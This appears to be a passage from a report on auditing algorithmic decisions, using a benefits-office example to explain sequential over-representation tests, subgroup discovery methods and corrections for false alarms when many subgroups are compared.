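Dai and colleagues propose a betting-style test that stays valid however often the analyst looks. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the subgroup's share of reports is no more than β times its share of the population. After each report, the analyst multiplies the stake by

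1 + λ × (x − β × p),

where x is 1 if the report comes from the subgroup and 0 if it does not, p is the subgroup's share of the population, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet.

For platform workers p is 0.01. Suppose the office tests whether they are over-represented at all, so β is 1, and always bets the maximum, so λ is 1. Each appeal from a platform worker multiplies the stake by 1.99, and each appeal from anyone else multiplies it by 0.99. If platform workers really lodged 1 per cent of appeals, the average multiplier would be

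0.01 × 1.99 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 1,

and the stake would not grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check after every appeal, stop as soon as the stake reaches 20 and still have at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

Platform workers actually lodge 2 per cent of appeals. If their appeals arrive at an even pace, they lodge 16 of the first 800, and the stake reaches 1.99^16 × 0.99^784, or about 23, which would give the office its warning within five months.

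The full method updates λ after each report, using the reports so far, which helps the stake grow faster when there is something to find. When the analyst tests many subgroups together, the stake for each must reach a higher level to correct for their number.

The basic version assumes that each report is an independent draw, which would be false if a union helped 30 couriers appeal in the same week. Dai and colleagues explain that this assumption can be relaxed. The analyst also has to keep the population shares up to date, or a subgroup that is merely growing will look over-represented.

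### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 subgroups by sex and age and processed the reports in the order they arrived, allowing a 10 per cent chance of any false alarm. With β set to 2, the betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, around the time the vaccine was authorised for 12- to 15-year-olds. Later medical studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk.

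Dai and colleagues chose a factor of two because they assumed that no subgroup files mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. If that holds, any larger excess must include some real cases. A stricter factor of three delayed the first alarm only to the 80th report. The result also depended little on the order of the reports. When they shuffled the reports 100 times, the test flagged a subgroup within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the runs.

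This was a favourable case because the researchers knew to look for myocarditis, which doctors had begun to suspect in early 2021, and the excess among young men was large. They had to estimate each subgroup's share of vaccinations by multiplying the share for its age band by the share for its sex.

Mortgages were harder. The news site The Markup had found racial disparities in US loan approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took data on about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders, divided them into 115 subgroups by race, sex and age, and defined harm as the refusal of someone whose debts were low relative to income. Nobody had collected reports from these applicants, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. These are the average results for the betting-style test over 100 random orderings:

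| Who reports | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged subgroup | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone the lenders refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

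The test found subgroups with a truly high risk even when most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm. It needed far more reports at the higher factor, and in one run of the hardest combination it raised no alarm within 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low factor and raising it later, which their method allows.

Another test is quicker but only approximately valid. In a simulation where applicants with poor finances did most of the reporting and β was 1.6, the first subgroup it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, barely above the population average. Some subgroups in that simulation had a report-to-incidence ratio 2.7 times the average, so Proposition 3.2 guarantees only a relative risk of at least 1.6 / 2.7, or about 0.6, which is not evidence of extra harm.

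Small subgroups are harder to detect in all these tests. If two subgroups are over-represented by the same factor, the larger one will usually trigger an alarm first. The mortgage study left out any subgroup with less than 0.1 per cent of applicants.

### Subgroups that never appeal

If none of the 400 refused platform workers had appealed, they would have no overturn rate, and their share of appeals would be zero. Proposition 3.2 supports conclusions only from over-representation, so it would give no information about them, whether the office had been right about all of them or wrong about all of them.

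People have many reasons not to appeal. In *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations on government AI systems, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that people on low incomes often cannot pay a lawyer, free legal services have little capacity, and an appeal can mean confusing paperwork and time away from work or caring for others. Some people may not realise that software influenced the decision. Platform workers lose pay for every hour they spend on a form, and may have found other work before the deadline.

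Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may point to flaws in the system. A low rate doesn't show that the system is sound, but it can still be informative. If one in ten refused applicants appeals, 400 refusals should lead to about 40 appeals, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation for having none. With 20 refusals, there would be a 12 per cent chance of having no appeals, so the office could conclude nothing from their absence.

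A subgroup that appeals less often than expected is a good candidate for re-review, which does not depend on anyone complaining. The office can also test the effect of making appeals easier, for example by telephoning a random half of refused platform workers to explain how to appeal. If the workers it calls win many more reversals than the others, wrong refusals had been going unappealed.

### One appeal that applies to many people

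An appeal can help people who never lodged one if it reveals a fault that affected everyone in the same position. Landau and colleagues list several ways a decision can go wrong. The data about one person may be inaccurate, in which case a correction helps only that person. A tool that works on probabilities will make some mistakes even when nothing is broken. But if the software applies the law incorrectly, it will make the same mistake in every similar case.

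The courier's appeal is of this last kind, because the office used the same formula for everyone paid weekly. If the log keeps the original payments, the office can recalculate the incomes of all 400 refused platform workers from a four-week average and score the workers again. Suppose this moves 120 people below the income limit, and 26 of them had already won an appeal while the other 94 had never appealed. The office can then contact those 94 without waiting for them to complain. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies keep enough records to reproduce any decision, including the version of the system that made it, and the office needs those records to redo the scoring.

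Courts have examined many faults like this. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas studied 71 dockets (official case records) from US federal and state courts, all concerning decisions that relied on algorithms in disability, unemployment or food assistance programmes. She found that outcomes departed from the law when flawed data, poor design choices or a system's inherent limits interfered with turning legal rules into computer logic. She argues that these errors need legal and organisational oversight as well as technical repairs, because they are neither isolated glitches nor purely technical.

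A lawsuit can force an agency to explain how its system works, which an individual appeal may never do. An appeal body can correct the courier's income and close the case without asking where the €2,643 figure came from. According to Dai and colleagues, discrimination suits over algorithms often begin with one person's experience and proceed as class actions.

The 71 dockets cannot show how common such failures are, because they include only disputes that reached a court. A subgroup whose members rarely appeal is also unlikely to sue. The study is more useful as a guide to what an analyst can check after finding a cluster of reversals: the data, the design and the translation of the law.

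### Whether organisations learn from reversals

An organisation can lose the same kind of appeal hundreds of times without changing anything. JUSTICE (2021), a British law reform charity, reported in *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions had a three-tier system for checking the quality of its decisions, but did not appear to have any process for finding out why appeals so often succeeded and making changes as a result. JUSTICE based this on its research and on discussions with claimants, their advisers and the department. The department may have changed its practice since 2021.

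The American record is not much better. Medicare Advantage insurers lost more than 80 per cent of appeals in every year from 2019 to 2024, even though the Inspector General had already raised concerns about their high reversal rate for 2014–16. They may still have learned something from those reversals, because an insurer that corrects one kind of mistake can lose most of the remaining appeals if only people with strong cases bring them. But an insurer that saves money on every denial nobody appeals has little financial reason to prevent the denials it later reverses.

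Regulators can look for patterns themselves if they have detailed data. In 2025 Massachusetts required private insurers to provide prior authorisation figures for each type of service. It then banned prior authorisation for a wide range of services, including some that insurers nearly always approved, as KFF reports. The state relied more on data about requests and approvals than on appeals, but it could see which services were involved.

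The federal agency that runs Medicare does not yet have equivalent data. HHS OIG recommended that the agency regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor, and investigate why overturn rates vary widely. The agency neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations, and both remain open. It is running a pilot to collect more detailed figures in 2026 and expects to require them in 2027.

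## How candidate subgroups are searched for

Platform workers are easy to study because the benefits office has already identified them as a group. To find groups that nobody has named, an analyst needs a subgroup search, which automatically looks for subgroups with unusually many errors. Computer scientists also call this slice discovery, where "slice" means subgroup.

A search for subgroups requires three choices. The first is what may count as a subgroup, which could be any combination of recorded facts or any cluster of similar cases. The second is a score to rank the subgroups. The third is a search method, because there are usually too many subgroups to check one by one. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) points out that even 100 fields with two values each give more than 1.3 million rules of up to three conditions.

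### Weighing error rate against size

A search that ranks subgroups by error rate alone will mostly return tiny ones. Among 20,000 refusals there are bound to be sets of three people with the same postcode and similar rent whom the office happened to refuse wrongly. A search that ranks them by number of errors will mostly return huge ones. Many scores therefore combine the two. Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, multiply the performance gap by a power of the subgroup's size. With error rates, their formula becomes

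score = size^α × (error rate in the subgroup − overall error rate),

where α is the weight the analyst gives to size. Suppose the office knows which refusals were wrong, and compares platform workers with applicants over 60:

| | Platform workers | Applicants over 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 400 | 4,000 |
| Error rate among refusals | 35% | 20% |
| Gap from the overall rate of 14% | 0.21 | 0.06 |
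| Score with α = 0 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Score with α = 0.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Score with α = 1 | 84 | 240 |

Platform workers rank first when α is below about 0.54, and the over-60s rank first above that. When α is 1, the score is the number of wrong refusals beyond what the overall rate would produce. That suits an office that wants to correct as many errors as possible, but it is a poor choice for finding small groups, including many unrepresented ones. A subgroup of 100 people would score only 86 even if the office had wrongly refused all of them.

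In *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that any such score fixes the trade-off in advance. They also show that giving weight to size does not remove the effects of chance. They simulated a population in which one subgroup, with 8 per cent of the people, had truly unusual outcomes and another, with 15 per cent, was no different from everyone else. With 30 cases from the smaller subgroup, a size-weighted score ranked the larger one first more than 20 per cent of the time. Their measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can't be negative, so chance variation can only raise the score of a subgroup with no real difference. The error gap in the formula above can be negative, so it is less prone to this problem.

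Their alternative is to set a minimum size, find the most unusual subgroup that meets it, and repeat this for other minimum sizes. The office might ask for the worst-served subgroup with at least 100 refusals, then 400, then 4,000. It would find both platform workers and the over-60s without choosing α.

### Combining recorded facts into rules

The simplest kind of subgroup is a rule such as "paid weekly and household of two". An early program for finding such rules comes from Chung, Kraska and colleagues, in *Slice Finder* (2018). It works as follows:

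1. Turn numbers into ranges, such as a rent of €700 to €800, so that each field has a limited set of values.
2. List the subgroups with a single condition, and put the largest first.
3. Take the largest subgroup and compare the model's errors in it with its errors on all other cases.
4. If the difference is big enough, report the subgroup. If not, add one more condition in every possible way and put the resulting subgroups back in the queue.
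5. Stop after a set number of results.

The program measures the difference as an effect size, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the average of the two groups' standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Platform workers have an error rate of 35 per cent, against 14 per cent for everyone else, which gives an effect size of 0.51. The effect size for the over-60s is only 0.19.

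With a minimum effect size of 0.4, the program would report platform workers and keep searching the over-60s for worse-served groups. With a minimum of 0.15, it would report the over-60s as a whole and skip every subgroup inside them, even if nearly all the errors concerned people over 60 who live alone. An analyst should therefore try several settings.

When a field has very many values, the program keeps the most frequent ones and pools the rest as "other", which can hide a subgroup. If the office's payer field contains 3,000 names, the smaller delivery apps could end up in "other" along with bakeries. An analyst who suspects this can sort the payers into types before the search.

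Chung and colleagues ran their search on the training data. That search can't find a subgroup missing from the data, so the office has to search its decision log instead. The program can also compare a model's errors in two data sets, such as records from two periods.

Divisi, the program by Sivaraman and colleagues, saves time by building only rules that fit at least one case in a small random sample (100 cases by default). For each sampled case, it scores every single condition the case meets and keeps the best 50. It then adds a second condition to each of those, keeps the best again, and adds a third. This method, called beam search, can miss a subgroup if none of the subgroup's conditions looks unusual on its own.

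A subgroup's chance of appearing in the sample depends on its share of the cases, and hardly at all on the size of the log. Platform workers are 1 per cent of the office's applicants, so 100 random cases have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. The program can also sample only from cases with a bad result. Platform workers account for 32 of the 1,000 refusals that the office reversed on appeal, so drawing the 100 cases from those refusals raises the chance to 96 per cent. But the default settings discard subgroups with less than 1 per cent of cases, which would rule out couriers with children and only just keeps platform workers.

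In a test on 200,000 reviews with 2,000 features, Divisi was up to about 100 times as fast as an exhaustive search, but a fast search can still return uninformative subgroups. Sivaraman and colleagues also searched census records for errors by a model that predicts high incomes. One subgroup they found, married people with no capital gains or losses, had an error rate of 25.3 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent for everyone. It contains 38 per cent of the records and about five in six of the errors, so it is too broad to suggest a cause.

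### Searching thoroughly with SubROC

Siegl and colleagues search all the rules up to a chosen length, but skip those that cannot reach the top of the list. Suppose a subgroup has 500 refusals, of which 30 were wrong. Adding conditions can only remove people, so the best possible result is a smaller subgroup containing just those 30. With α at 1, its score would be 30 × (1 − 0.14), or about 26. If the program needs only ten subgroups and has already found ten that score above 80, it can skip every narrower version of this one. On a large census data set, an upper bound of this kind cut one search from about 20 hours to 12 minutes. With some other settings, calculating the bounds took more time than it saved.

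Their main performance measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who qualifies than to one who does not. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and random scores would give 0.5.

They tested two versions of the search. The basic version ranked subgroups only by how far their AUC fell below the overall figure. The full version also gave weight to size, favoured subgroups with a balance of outcomes, and marked down rules that added little to a broader rule. It then tested whether chance could explain each gap. These are the results for AUC:

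| Data set and number of records | Average subgroup size, basic | Average subgroup size, full | Basic top 5 that passed the chance test | Full candidates that passed the chance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 199,523 | 25 | 6,753 | 1 | 99 of 100 |
| Adult, 48,842 | 27 | 6,492 | 0 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank, 45,211 | 22 | 311 | 0 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit, 30,000 | 24 | 1,506 | 0 | 38 of 100 |
| Approval, 690 | 29 | None found | 0 | 0 of 41 |

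The basic version returned subgroups close to the minimum size of 20, with an average AUC gap of 0.64 to 0.95. In groups this small, one person can cause a gap that large. If 24 people in a group of 25 have the same outcome, ranking the other one badly can reduce the AUC to zero. The full version found gaps of only 0.05 to 0.16 in much larger subgroups. On the Adult data, these subgroups contained on average about half of the records searched, which is too many to be much use to an analyst looking for a neglected minority.

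Siegl and colleagues also planted a fault by reversing the model's scores for a subgroup of 54 people in the Adult data, less than half a per cent of the records they searched. This lowered the subgroup's AUC from 0.90 to 0.10. The full version of the search ranked the subgroup first with every weighting they tried, while the basic version missed it. When they replaced AUC with either of two other ranking measures, the search found nothing that overlapped much with the altered subgroup.

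AUC is good at detecting an extreme fault like reversed scores, but it can miss the kind of error that may matter most to the benefits office. If the model scored every platform worker 0.3 too low, it would still rank them in the right order. Their AUC would be unchanged, even though many who qualified would fall below the threshold of 0.50. The office should therefore also search by the error rate of the decisions.

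### Grouping similar cases

An X-ray or a caseworker's note has no ready-made fields from which to build rules, so other methods turn each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and group cases whose numbers are close. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) produces the embeddings with a model trained on both images and text. It then clusters the cases by embedding, true outcome and prediction together, so that each cluster contains similar cases with similar errors. Finally, it searches for a phrase whose embedding matches the cluster.

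The clustering step needs both the inputs and the model's predictions. *AIA²* (2026) explains that grouping by inputs alone ignores what the model does with them, while grouping by predictions alone puts unrelated cases together.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems they had set up, each with a known subgroup that a model did badly on. Domino found the right subgroup in 36 per cent of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35 per cent. Some of the subgroups were rare in training, making up 1 to 10 per cent of a category, but none were completely absent.

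In a 2025 study of chest X-rays, Bissoto and colleagues used a simplified version of Domino and found poorly served groups that no recorded attribute explained. Their version leaves the true outcomes out of the clustering, so it can group cases with no known outcome, such as most refused applicants. Measuring a group's error rate still requires some known outcomes.

The first test of the method used X-rays with planted faults. Some images had bright vertical lines added and some had a hospital tag, and both marks were more common on images showing an enlarged heart. In the strongest version, each mark appeared on 80 per cent of those images and 20 per cent of the rest. A model trained on these images did worse when the marks were no longer correlated with an enlarged heart. Someone who knew only about the lines would have seen only a small part of the problem. The clustering had no information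 about either mark, but the model's accuracy on the groups it produced matched its accuracy on the real combinations of marks.

Conspicuous marks are easier to find than most real causes of error. But the method also found a group of 721 harmless and 17 malignant lesions among unaltered photographs of skin lesions. The model classified only 5 per cent of this group correctly, so it must have classified at least 680 of the harmless lesions as malignant.

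*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at 15 groups of chest X-rays. The model's accuracy ranged from 61 to 92 per cent across these groups, compared with 80 to 94 per cent across groups defined by recorded attributes. In the least accurate group, the model had diagnosed an enlarged heart in almost every patient. This diagnosis was the group's only clear common feature, and it describes the model's behaviour rather than the patients.

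Another group consisted largely of men with a high body mass index. The model's accuracy for them was 89 per cent, slightly above average, but it detected only 10 per cent of the enlarged hearts. Most of the group did not have the condition, so the missed cases barely affected accuracy. The benefits office could overlook a similar subgroup if it counted wrong approvals and wrong refusals together, so it should search for each type of error separately.

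The embedding also affects what the members of a group appear to have in common. When the researchers switched from a general image model to one trained on biomedical material, the gaps in accuracy were similar, but the groups were more closely associated with lung disease and less with body mass index. For a benefits log, an embedding that includes the caseworkers' notes might place the courier with other couriers rather than with people on a steady wage.

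### Predicting where the model is wrong

A third approach is to train a second model to predict the first model's mistakes. The analyst marks each case with a known outcome as right or wrong, then trains a decision tree on the fields in the log. The tree splits the cases by a series of conditions, such as whether an applicant is paid weekly and then whether they earned more than twice as much in their best week as in their worst. Each path through the tree is a rule that defines a group, and the analyst can rank the groups by their error rates on cases that weren't used to build the tree.

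*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) mentions AFISP, a medical tool with a similar aim, from *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*. AFISP finds groups of patients on whom a model does poorly and describes them in readable terms.

Yang and colleagues give a mathematical reason for starting with a tree. They assume that the population divides into regions and that everyone in the same region has the same chance of each outcome. They prove that the most unusual subgroup of a given minimum size can then be made from whole regions plus, at most, part of one more. An analyst can therefore estimate the regions once and choose among them for any minimum size. Finding the best combination is still computationally hard, so Yang and colleagues add the most promising region at each step.

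Across 19 data sets, this simple procedure had the best average rank for a wide range of minimum sizes. The outcomes tested were numbers, such as prices. The theory also applies to right-or-wrong labels, but the experiments do not show how well the procedure works with them.

### How the log field changes the result

All these methods need a target, the thing that a subgroup is supposed to have too much of. Sivaraman and colleagues designed Divisi to accept any yes-or-no field, so an analyst can search for overrides or overturned appeals as easily as for errors. The results may be very different. Suppose the office compares four subgroups:

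| Subgroup | Recommended refusals that staff overrode | Refusals overturned on appeal | Novelty | Wrong refusals, by re-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform workers | 11% | 8% | High | 35% |
| People in emergency housing | 90% | 1% | Low | 10% |
| Tenants with a free legal adviser | 2% | 13% | Low | 14% |
| Residents of a newly built district | 2% | 5% | High | 14% |
| All applicants | 2% | 5% | – | 14% |

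A search for overrides ranks people in emergency housing first because of the standing rule to approve them. A search for overturned appeals ranks the tenants first because their adviser helps them challenge almost every wrong refusal, although the office is wrong about them no more often than about others. A search for novelty finds platform workers and the new district, whose postcode was missing from the training data, but doesn't show which of these groups the model misjudges.

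A search can rank subgroups by how often the office was wrong only if its target is the re-review result, which is also the target with the fewest cases. If the office has re-reviewed 200 files, most narrow subgroups will contain at most two of them, which is too few for any search to reveal much. It makes more sense to use the fields that cover thousands of cases to find candidate subgroups, and then re-review a sample from each.

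If an analyst merges the fields and counts a recommendation as an error when staff overrode it or an appeal reversed it, every refusal that nobody challenged counts as correct. The merged label therefore hides the most errors in groups whose members rarely appeal. By this measure, the model is wrong about 18 per cent of the platform workers it recommended refusing (82 of 450) and 7 per cent of other applicants, whereas the estimates that include the re-review are 42 and 16 per cent. The merged label also leaves people in emergency housing at the top of the list, with a rate of at least 90 per cent.

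Adding the re-review findings to the merged label creates a new distortion. The 30 errors found in the re-review of platform workers raise their merged rate from 18 to 25 per cent. The 10 errors found in an equally large sample of other applicants leave that group's rate at 7 per cent, because the group is so large. The gap has grown only because the office re-reviewed a larger share of platform workers.

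Running a separate search for each target and showing the rates side by side is safer than combining the targets into one label. In the table, platform workers are the only subgroup above average on every measure. Since each measure has different weaknesses, that is a better reason to investigate them than a high score on a combined label.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A cluster of cases is of little use unless someone can say what its members have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can do this correctly. They trained a model to detect objects in photographs and recruited 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each student looked at 12 sets of 20 photographs and, for each set, described a kind of photograph on which the model did badly. Some sets came from Domino, some from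 a similar program called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's mistakes.

The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

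| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only Domino was clearly better than random mistakes. With so few participants, the difference for PlaneSpot could have been chance.

Sets that were easy to describe were no more likely to be described correctly. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted what the student had written, the description was correct 60 per cent of the time, about the same as for the two programs overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the programs are built to pick out photographs the model got wrong. A program might choose 20 photographs of snowy scenes in which the model missed a stop sign, and leave out hundreds of snowy scenes in which it found one. Snow would then seem to be the problem even if it made no difference to the model's accuracy.

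The benefits office could make the same mistake if it read 20 wrong refusals from one cluster, noticed that most concerned couriers, and concluded that the model misjudges couriers. It should also count the couriers the model judged correctly. Having more than one person read the files would also help. Three students described each set, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the sets from Domino and PlaneSpot.

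### Language models that propose subgroups

Some recent methods use a language model to suggest what a group has in common. *CASPER* (2026) describes one for images, in which a program retrieves sentences related to the errors and a language model uses them to propose features that the image model may be wrongly relying on. Images without those features become a candidate subgroup. For example, models that detect collapsed lungs have learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The candidate subgroup would be patients without a drain, whose collapsed lungs the model may miss.

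*GH-ESD* (2025) starts with hypotheses and tests them more strictly. It scores how strongly each case matches a hypothesis, then checks whether the error rate rises steadily as the match gets stronger. At the benefits office, a language model could read the notes on overridden cases and propose "irregular income through an app" as a hypothesis. If the office then found error rates of 13 per cent for cases with no match, 22 per cent for a weak match and 36 per cent for a strong one, the hypothesis would be more believable than if it depended on one convenient cut-off.

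The proposals still need checking. *CB-SLICE* (2026) warns that explanations may inherit biases from the language model that produced them. A language model might suggest "migrant workers" because the phrase often appears near "delivery apps" in its training text, even if nationality has nothing to do with the errors. *Measurement Under Selection* accepts such methods for proposing candidates, as long as the analyst validates the candidates separately. If the language model was given the cases the office got wrong, the analyst should test its suggestions on other cases.

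### Rules that describe only part of the affected group

A readable rule can be accurate and still leave out many of the people affected. Sivaraman and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to find clear rules that capture a model's errors exactly. Divisi therefore has separate rankings for the error rate within a subgroup and the share of all errors that the subgroup covers. Suppose a search of the 20,000 refusals returns these two rules:

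| Rule | Refusals | Wrong refusals | Error rate | Wrongly refused platform workers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer is one of the three largest apps | 250 | 100 | 40% | 100 of 140 |
| Paid weekly, and best week more than twice the worst | 600 | 200 | 33% | 130 of 140 |

The first rule has the higher error rate and is easier to explain to a manager. If the office reopened only the cases that fit this rule, it would miss 40 wrongly refused platform workers, perhaps because they work for smaller apps. The second rule covers most of them, along with 70 other wrongly refused people, such as seasonal farm workers. It also comes closer to the cause of the errors, which is the conversion of weekly pay. That conversion can harm people whose pay varies, whether or not they work through an app.

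Most rule-based methods join conditions only with "and". Yang and colleagues point out that the best subgroup is often a union of several rules, so a search for one "and" rule will generally miss part of it. Suppose the office's software mishandles both people paid weekly with varying pay and people paid per job with long gaps between payments. The search may report only one of these groups, or report both as unrelated findings. An analyst can look for the missing group by removing the cases that the first rule covers and searching again.

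The description may also be incomplete because nobody recorded the relevant fact. Bissoto and colleagues (2026) found two groups of X-rays with similar recorded attributes on which the model's accuracy differed by six percentage points, and could not explain the difference. Pacemakers were common in another poorly served group, but not everyone in it had one, and some patients with pacemakers were in other groups.

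Even so, the group was useful. The researchers retrained the model to do better on it, without using pacemaker labels, then tested the new model on X-rays that other researchers had checked for pacemakers. For patients with pacemakers, its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without an enlarged heart, rose from 70.0 to 73.2 per cent. Only 200 X-rays in the test set had been checked, so the improvement could be due to a handful of images.

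## How a search produces false alarms

A false alarm is a subgroup that the search flags as badly served when its extra errors are due to chance. The search always ranks some subgroup worst, even when the model works equally well for all of them. False alarms become more likely as the search compares more subgroups, and they are most likely among subgroups with few cases.

### Why the worst subgroup looks bad

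Suppose the benefits office sorts its 2,000 appeals by the applicant's birthday and cuts the list into 50 groups of 40, each covering about a week of the year. Half of all appeals succeed, regardless of birthday, so each group should have about 20 successes. But by chance, the highest group will have about 27 on average (68 per cent) and the lowest about 13 (32 per cent). An analyst who saw only the highest group might wrongly conclude that the office misjudges people born in that week.

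The next year, about half the appeals from people born in that week would succeed, because only luck had put the group at the top. Statisticians call this drop the winner's curse. It also affects subgroups with a real problem. If platform workers came top of a search with an overturn rate of 80 per cent, their true rate is probably above average but somewhat below 80 per cent.

*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026), which concerns clinical trials, explains that a confidence interval is too narrow if researchers find a subgroup by searching the data but calculate the interval as though they had chosen the subgroup in advance. In the simulations of *Valuing Winners* (2026), the top-scoring candidate's result was most exaggerated when samples were small, data were noisy and several candidates had nearly equal merit. Some corrections overshot in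 those conditions and made the top scorer look worse than it was. When one candidate was far ahead of the rest, its result needed little correction.

Measures that summarize how unequally a model treats many groups have the same flaw. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six of them, including the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. In simulations that divided about 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 equal groups, all six measures overstated the true inequality, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore seem more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even if the true differences were the same.

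Their remedy uses the variance, a measure of how widely the groups' rates are spread:

corrected variance = variance of the measured rates − average sampling variance of those rates.

Each birthday group's success rate has a sampling variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 40, or 0.00625. The variance across the measured rates would also be about 0.00625, so subtracting the sampling variance would leave a corrected figure close to zero.

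Analysts often estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and recalculating the result each time. Lum and colleagues found that bootstrapping adds noise, which needs a second correction. In simulations with 100 equally well-served groups, 95 per cent intervals included the true variance of zero more than 99 per cent of the time with the second correction, and never without it. For a model that predicts high incomes from US census records, uncorrected intervals showed clear differences between racial groups and between age groups in the share of high earners the model identified, but the corrected intervals were compatible with no difference.

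### Correcting for the number of subgroups

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the subgroup is no different from the rest. If half of all appeals succeed, the probability that 32 or more out of 40 succeed is about 0.00009. That would be very strong evidence of a difference if the office had tested only platform workers. But if it tests 1,000 subgroups at the 5 per cent level and none of them is different, it will get about 50 false alarms.

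The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of candidates, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5 per cent or less. With 500 candidate subgroups the limit is 0.0001 and platform workers pass, but with 1,000 it is 0.00005 and they fail on the same 40 appeals. The analyst therefore has to count every subgroup the search scored, including the ones it discarded, and every rerun with different settings.

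A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are false. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies the standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, to subgroups:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit equal to its rank, divided by the number of candidates, times the false discovery rate the analyst will accept.
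3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit.
4. Flag that subgroup and every subgroup above it.

Suppose the office tests 1,000 subgroups and accepts a rate of 5 per cent. These are the five smallest p-values, and all the later ones exceed their limits:

| Rank | Subgroup | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paid weekly, with varying pay | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | Platform workers | 0.00009 | 0.00010 |
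| 3 | Seasonal farm workers | 0.00018 | 0.00015 |
| 4 | Tenants with a free legal adviser | 0.00019 | 0.00020 |
| 5 | Residents of a newly built district | 0.00060 | 0.00025 |

The procedure flags the first four, including the farm workers, even though their p-value is over the limit. The Bonferroni correction would have flagged only the first. Passing the test shows only that an overturn rate is unusual. The tenants' rate, for example, may be due to their adviser.

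If no subgroup is truly worse off, every flag is false. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that the false discovery rate then equals the chance of raising at least one flag. In this case, controlling the false discovery rate protects an office from false alarms just as well as a Bonferroni correction would.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that flagging a subgroup and certifying that a model serves it well should meet different standards. A false certificate does more damage than a false flag, so they limit the chance of issuing even one. For flags, they control only the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. They tested the flagging method on ProPublica's reoffending records, looking for groups in which people who did not reoffend were rated high-risk at a rate at least five percentage points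 above average. With the false discovery rate limited to 10 per cent, the method flagged nearly every group aged under 25. The five-point margin is useful because, in a large enough log, even a trivial difference will have a tiny p-value.

Subgroups in a search usually overlap, so their p-values are not independent. Cherian and Candès show that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works in large samples if the outcome is yes or no, such as whether an appeal succeeded. Siegl and colleagues use a stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, which is valid for any overlap. With 1,000 candidates, it makes every limit about 7.5 times smaller, and platform workers would pass only if at least 14 subgroups did. *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (Hankin and Bartroff, 2024) extends this kind of control to reports that arrive over time.

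*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which describes the Slice Finder program, also discusses alpha-investing. The analyst starts with a budget of permitted error, uses part of it on each test and gains some back with each discovery. This method suits searches that test the most promising subgroups first, but its results depend on the order of the tests.

### Testing one subgroup on fresh cases

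The office can avoid most of these corrections by choosing one subgroup from the search and testing it alone on appeals the search did not use. With only one candidate, the ordinary 5 per cent level applies.

With 20 fresh appeals, at least 15 would have to succeed. If the true rate is 50 per cent, 15 or more successes happen about 2 per cent of the time, and 14 or more happen nearly 6 per cent of the time. If the true rate for platform workers is 80 per cent, the test will detect the difference about 80 per cent of the time, a probability statisticians call the test's power. Platform workers lodge 40 appeals a year, so the office would have to wait six months for 20 new ones.

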